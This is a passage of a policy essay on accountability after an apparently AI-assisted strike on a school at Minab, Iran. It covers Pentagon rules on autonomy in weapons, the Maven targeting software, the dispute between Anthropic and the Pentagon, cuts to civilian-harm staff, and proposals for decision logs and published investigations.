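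Assigning the final check to a named person would help if that person had the time and authority to do it. A safety lead had a similar effect in Srinivasan and colleagues' teams of AI agents.

The companies that build the software are harder to hold liable. US courts largely protect contractors that follow precise government specifications and disclose the dangers they know about. This seems reasonable if the government chose the specifications, because it should then answer for them.

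States answer for the combined conduct of their agencies, so the responsibility gap mostly disappears at the state level. The US is responsible for both the intelligence agency and Central Command, whichever was more at fault. But there is no way to enforce that responsibility. Neither the US nor Iran has joined the International Criminal Court, which in any case tries individuals rather than states.

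### Rules for weapons and software that only advises

The main US policy on autonomy in weapons is Pentagon Directive 3000.09, first issued in 2012. The January 2023 version requires designers of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It doesn't define "appropriate" or require a person to approve every attack, but it requires realistic testing, and senior officials must review certain autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding.

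The directive's main limit is that it governs only weapons. Maven nominates and ranks targets but doesn't fire at them, so it doesn't need the directive's review. Based on what has been published, the Minab strike raised no problem under the directive, because people approved the target and the missile flew to the coordinates they had chosen. The directive also exempts cyber capabilities, so it doesn't cover malware that selects its own targets.

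Some limit makes sense, because a directive that covered every program that informs an attack would apply to maps and spreadsheets. But the Pentagon could extend its testing and review requirements to software that nominates or ranks targets and still leave out most office software.

The 2026 dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon was also more about autonomous weapons than advice. Anthropic prohibited the use of Claude for fully autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. It argued that current models were not reliable enough for such weapons and that mass surveillance threatened civil liberties. The Pentagon wanted to use the model for any lawful purpose and argued that a supplier should not decide what the armed forces may do.

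When Anthropic refused to drop the restrictions, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to label the company a "supply chain risk". No US company had received that label before, and Anthropic sued, according to Gizmodo's *Outdated Targeting Data Blamed for Strike on Iranian School*.

The Pentagon's argument has some merit, because voters can remove a government but not a software company, and commanders need to know that their tools will keep working. But a supplier also has good reason to refuse uses for which it thinks its product is unsafe. Neither of Anthropic's restrictions covered target lists that officers approve, so the use most relevant to Minab would have continued even if Anthropic had got everything it asked for. Claude stayed in Maven during the early months of the war.

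International negotiations have focused on weapons too. On 21 November 2026, after 13 years of discussion, governments in Geneva agreed to start drafting rules on autonomous weapons. The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026) reports that experts have two years to produce a text, but governments have not decided whether it will be binding. The US had proposed a slower path to a nonbinding agreement.

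A reported understanding between the US and China would reach further, covering decision support as well as weapons. After President Trump met President Xi in Shenzhen in November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. But Voice of America reported that no written statement from the talks included this. The requirement is also weak, because an officer who approves a target after 20 seconds would still count as "involved".

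### The staff who were supposed to object

Witnesses told Congress on 16 September 2026 that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of AI-enabled decisions, according to *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026). Approval is a stronger check if someone has the job of looking for civilians. The Pentagon had a programme for this, Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response, but cut most of it before the war on Iran.

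Its staff studied civilian life in combat zones, advised commanders on strikes, and sometimes acted as a "red team" that argued against a strike. Defense One's *Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program. He axed it anyway* (2026), a ProPublica investigation, reports that the programme shrank from a little under 200 people to about two dozen, some of them part-time. Central Command said it needed at least nine of its 16 specialists but was left with one.

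Suppose the specialists had four weeks to examine 1,000 planned targets. One person working 40 hours a week would have less than ten minutes for each target, while sixteen people dividing the targets among them would have about two and a half hours for each.

Hegseth considered the programme "woke" and incompatible with "maximum lethality". The Army's acting secretary called it redundant. Early in 2025 Hegseth gave senior commanders three options: cut 65 percent of the staff, keep only a small office in Washington, or end the programme. Nine commanders chose the smallest cut, and the heads of the nuclear and cyber commands rejected all three. In a memo, Central Command warned that cuts would bring an "increased risk of target misidentification".

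Commands usually defend their own staff, so the memo is not neutral evidence. But these officers also had reason to please a new boss who wanted cuts, and the error they predicted apparently occurred at Minab. Current and former staff told ProPublica that nobody can know whether a larger team would have prevented civilian deaths in Iran. The memo is more useful for judging what officials could foresee, because after receiving it they could hardly call misidentification an unforeseeable risk.

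The cuts may also have been illegal. Congress requires the Pentagon to maintain a Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, whose staff fell from 40 to nine, according to The Intercept (2026). In May the Pentagon's inspector general found that the department had not fully implemented any of the required measures (The Intercept, *Internal Pentagon Report Reveals Hegseth Is Willfully Putting Civilians in Danger*, 2026). That month Representative Adam Smith told the Army secretary, "You are in violation of the law right now on civilian harm."

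Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's policy chief, proposed in April to restore the programme with 70 full-time staff. Before the cuts, the whole programme cost about $80 million a year. The 70 staff could have more influence than their number suggests if they reviewed both individual targets and the rules Maven uses to flag civilian sites.

### From general principles to one operation

Legal duties and ethical principles are general, but a planning team has to make specific decisions. *Operationalising responsible AI in the military domain* (2025) proposes the Military AI Responsibility Contextualisation (MARC) framework, a structured way to assess what responsible use of AI means in a particular operation. The framework is based on the view that no single standard suits all operations.

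The principle that people should exercise judgement over the use of force can require different checks in different settings. For a ship's gun that fires at incoming missiles over open water, it could mean that an officer checks the area for aircraft and then switches on automatic fire. For a list of buildings in a town, it could mean a recent image of each building, a search of public maps and a reviewer who does not use the target database. The ship's crew would be killed if the gun had to wait for checks like these, and approving the list of buildings with only the officer's check would repeat the conditions of Minab.

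The approach shares a weakness with Maathuis's framework for cyber operations. In both, the people who run an operation also decide what responsibility requires, so a command in a hurry can set itself an easy standard. Planners should write down the requirements before the operation, and someone outside the command should approve them. A few requirements, such as checking the age of the data, could apply to every planned strike on a building.

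### Records that would settle some of the arguments

Many of these disputes continue because nobody outside the Pentagon can see what happened. Bo recommends logging decisions in AI systems, possibly with a blockchain, a shared record that is very hard to alter secretly. This would stop someone from changing an entry after a disaster, but not from omitting an entry or recording something false. A copy of the log held by the inspector general would provide much of the same protection with simpler technology.

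For each strike, the log should record what the software displayed, how old the data were, which warnings appeared, and who dismissed them and why. At Minab, such a log might show whether a commander ignored a warning about the school or never received one, which could distinguish recklessness from negligence.

The Pentagon should also publish its investigations, with sensitive details removed. It released a redacted version of its Kunduz investigation in 2016, so secrecy does not prevent this. Kumar adds that an ordinary administrative inquiry may never consider whether war crimes occurred, so somebody has to tell investigators to examine this.

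Officers who fear prosecution may keep their doubts out of a log. The US Air Force has dealt with a similar problem in aviation. After a serious accident, it can run a confidential safety investigation, in which witnesses can speak more freely, and a separate one that produces a public report. The Pentagon could do the same after a strike that kills civilians.
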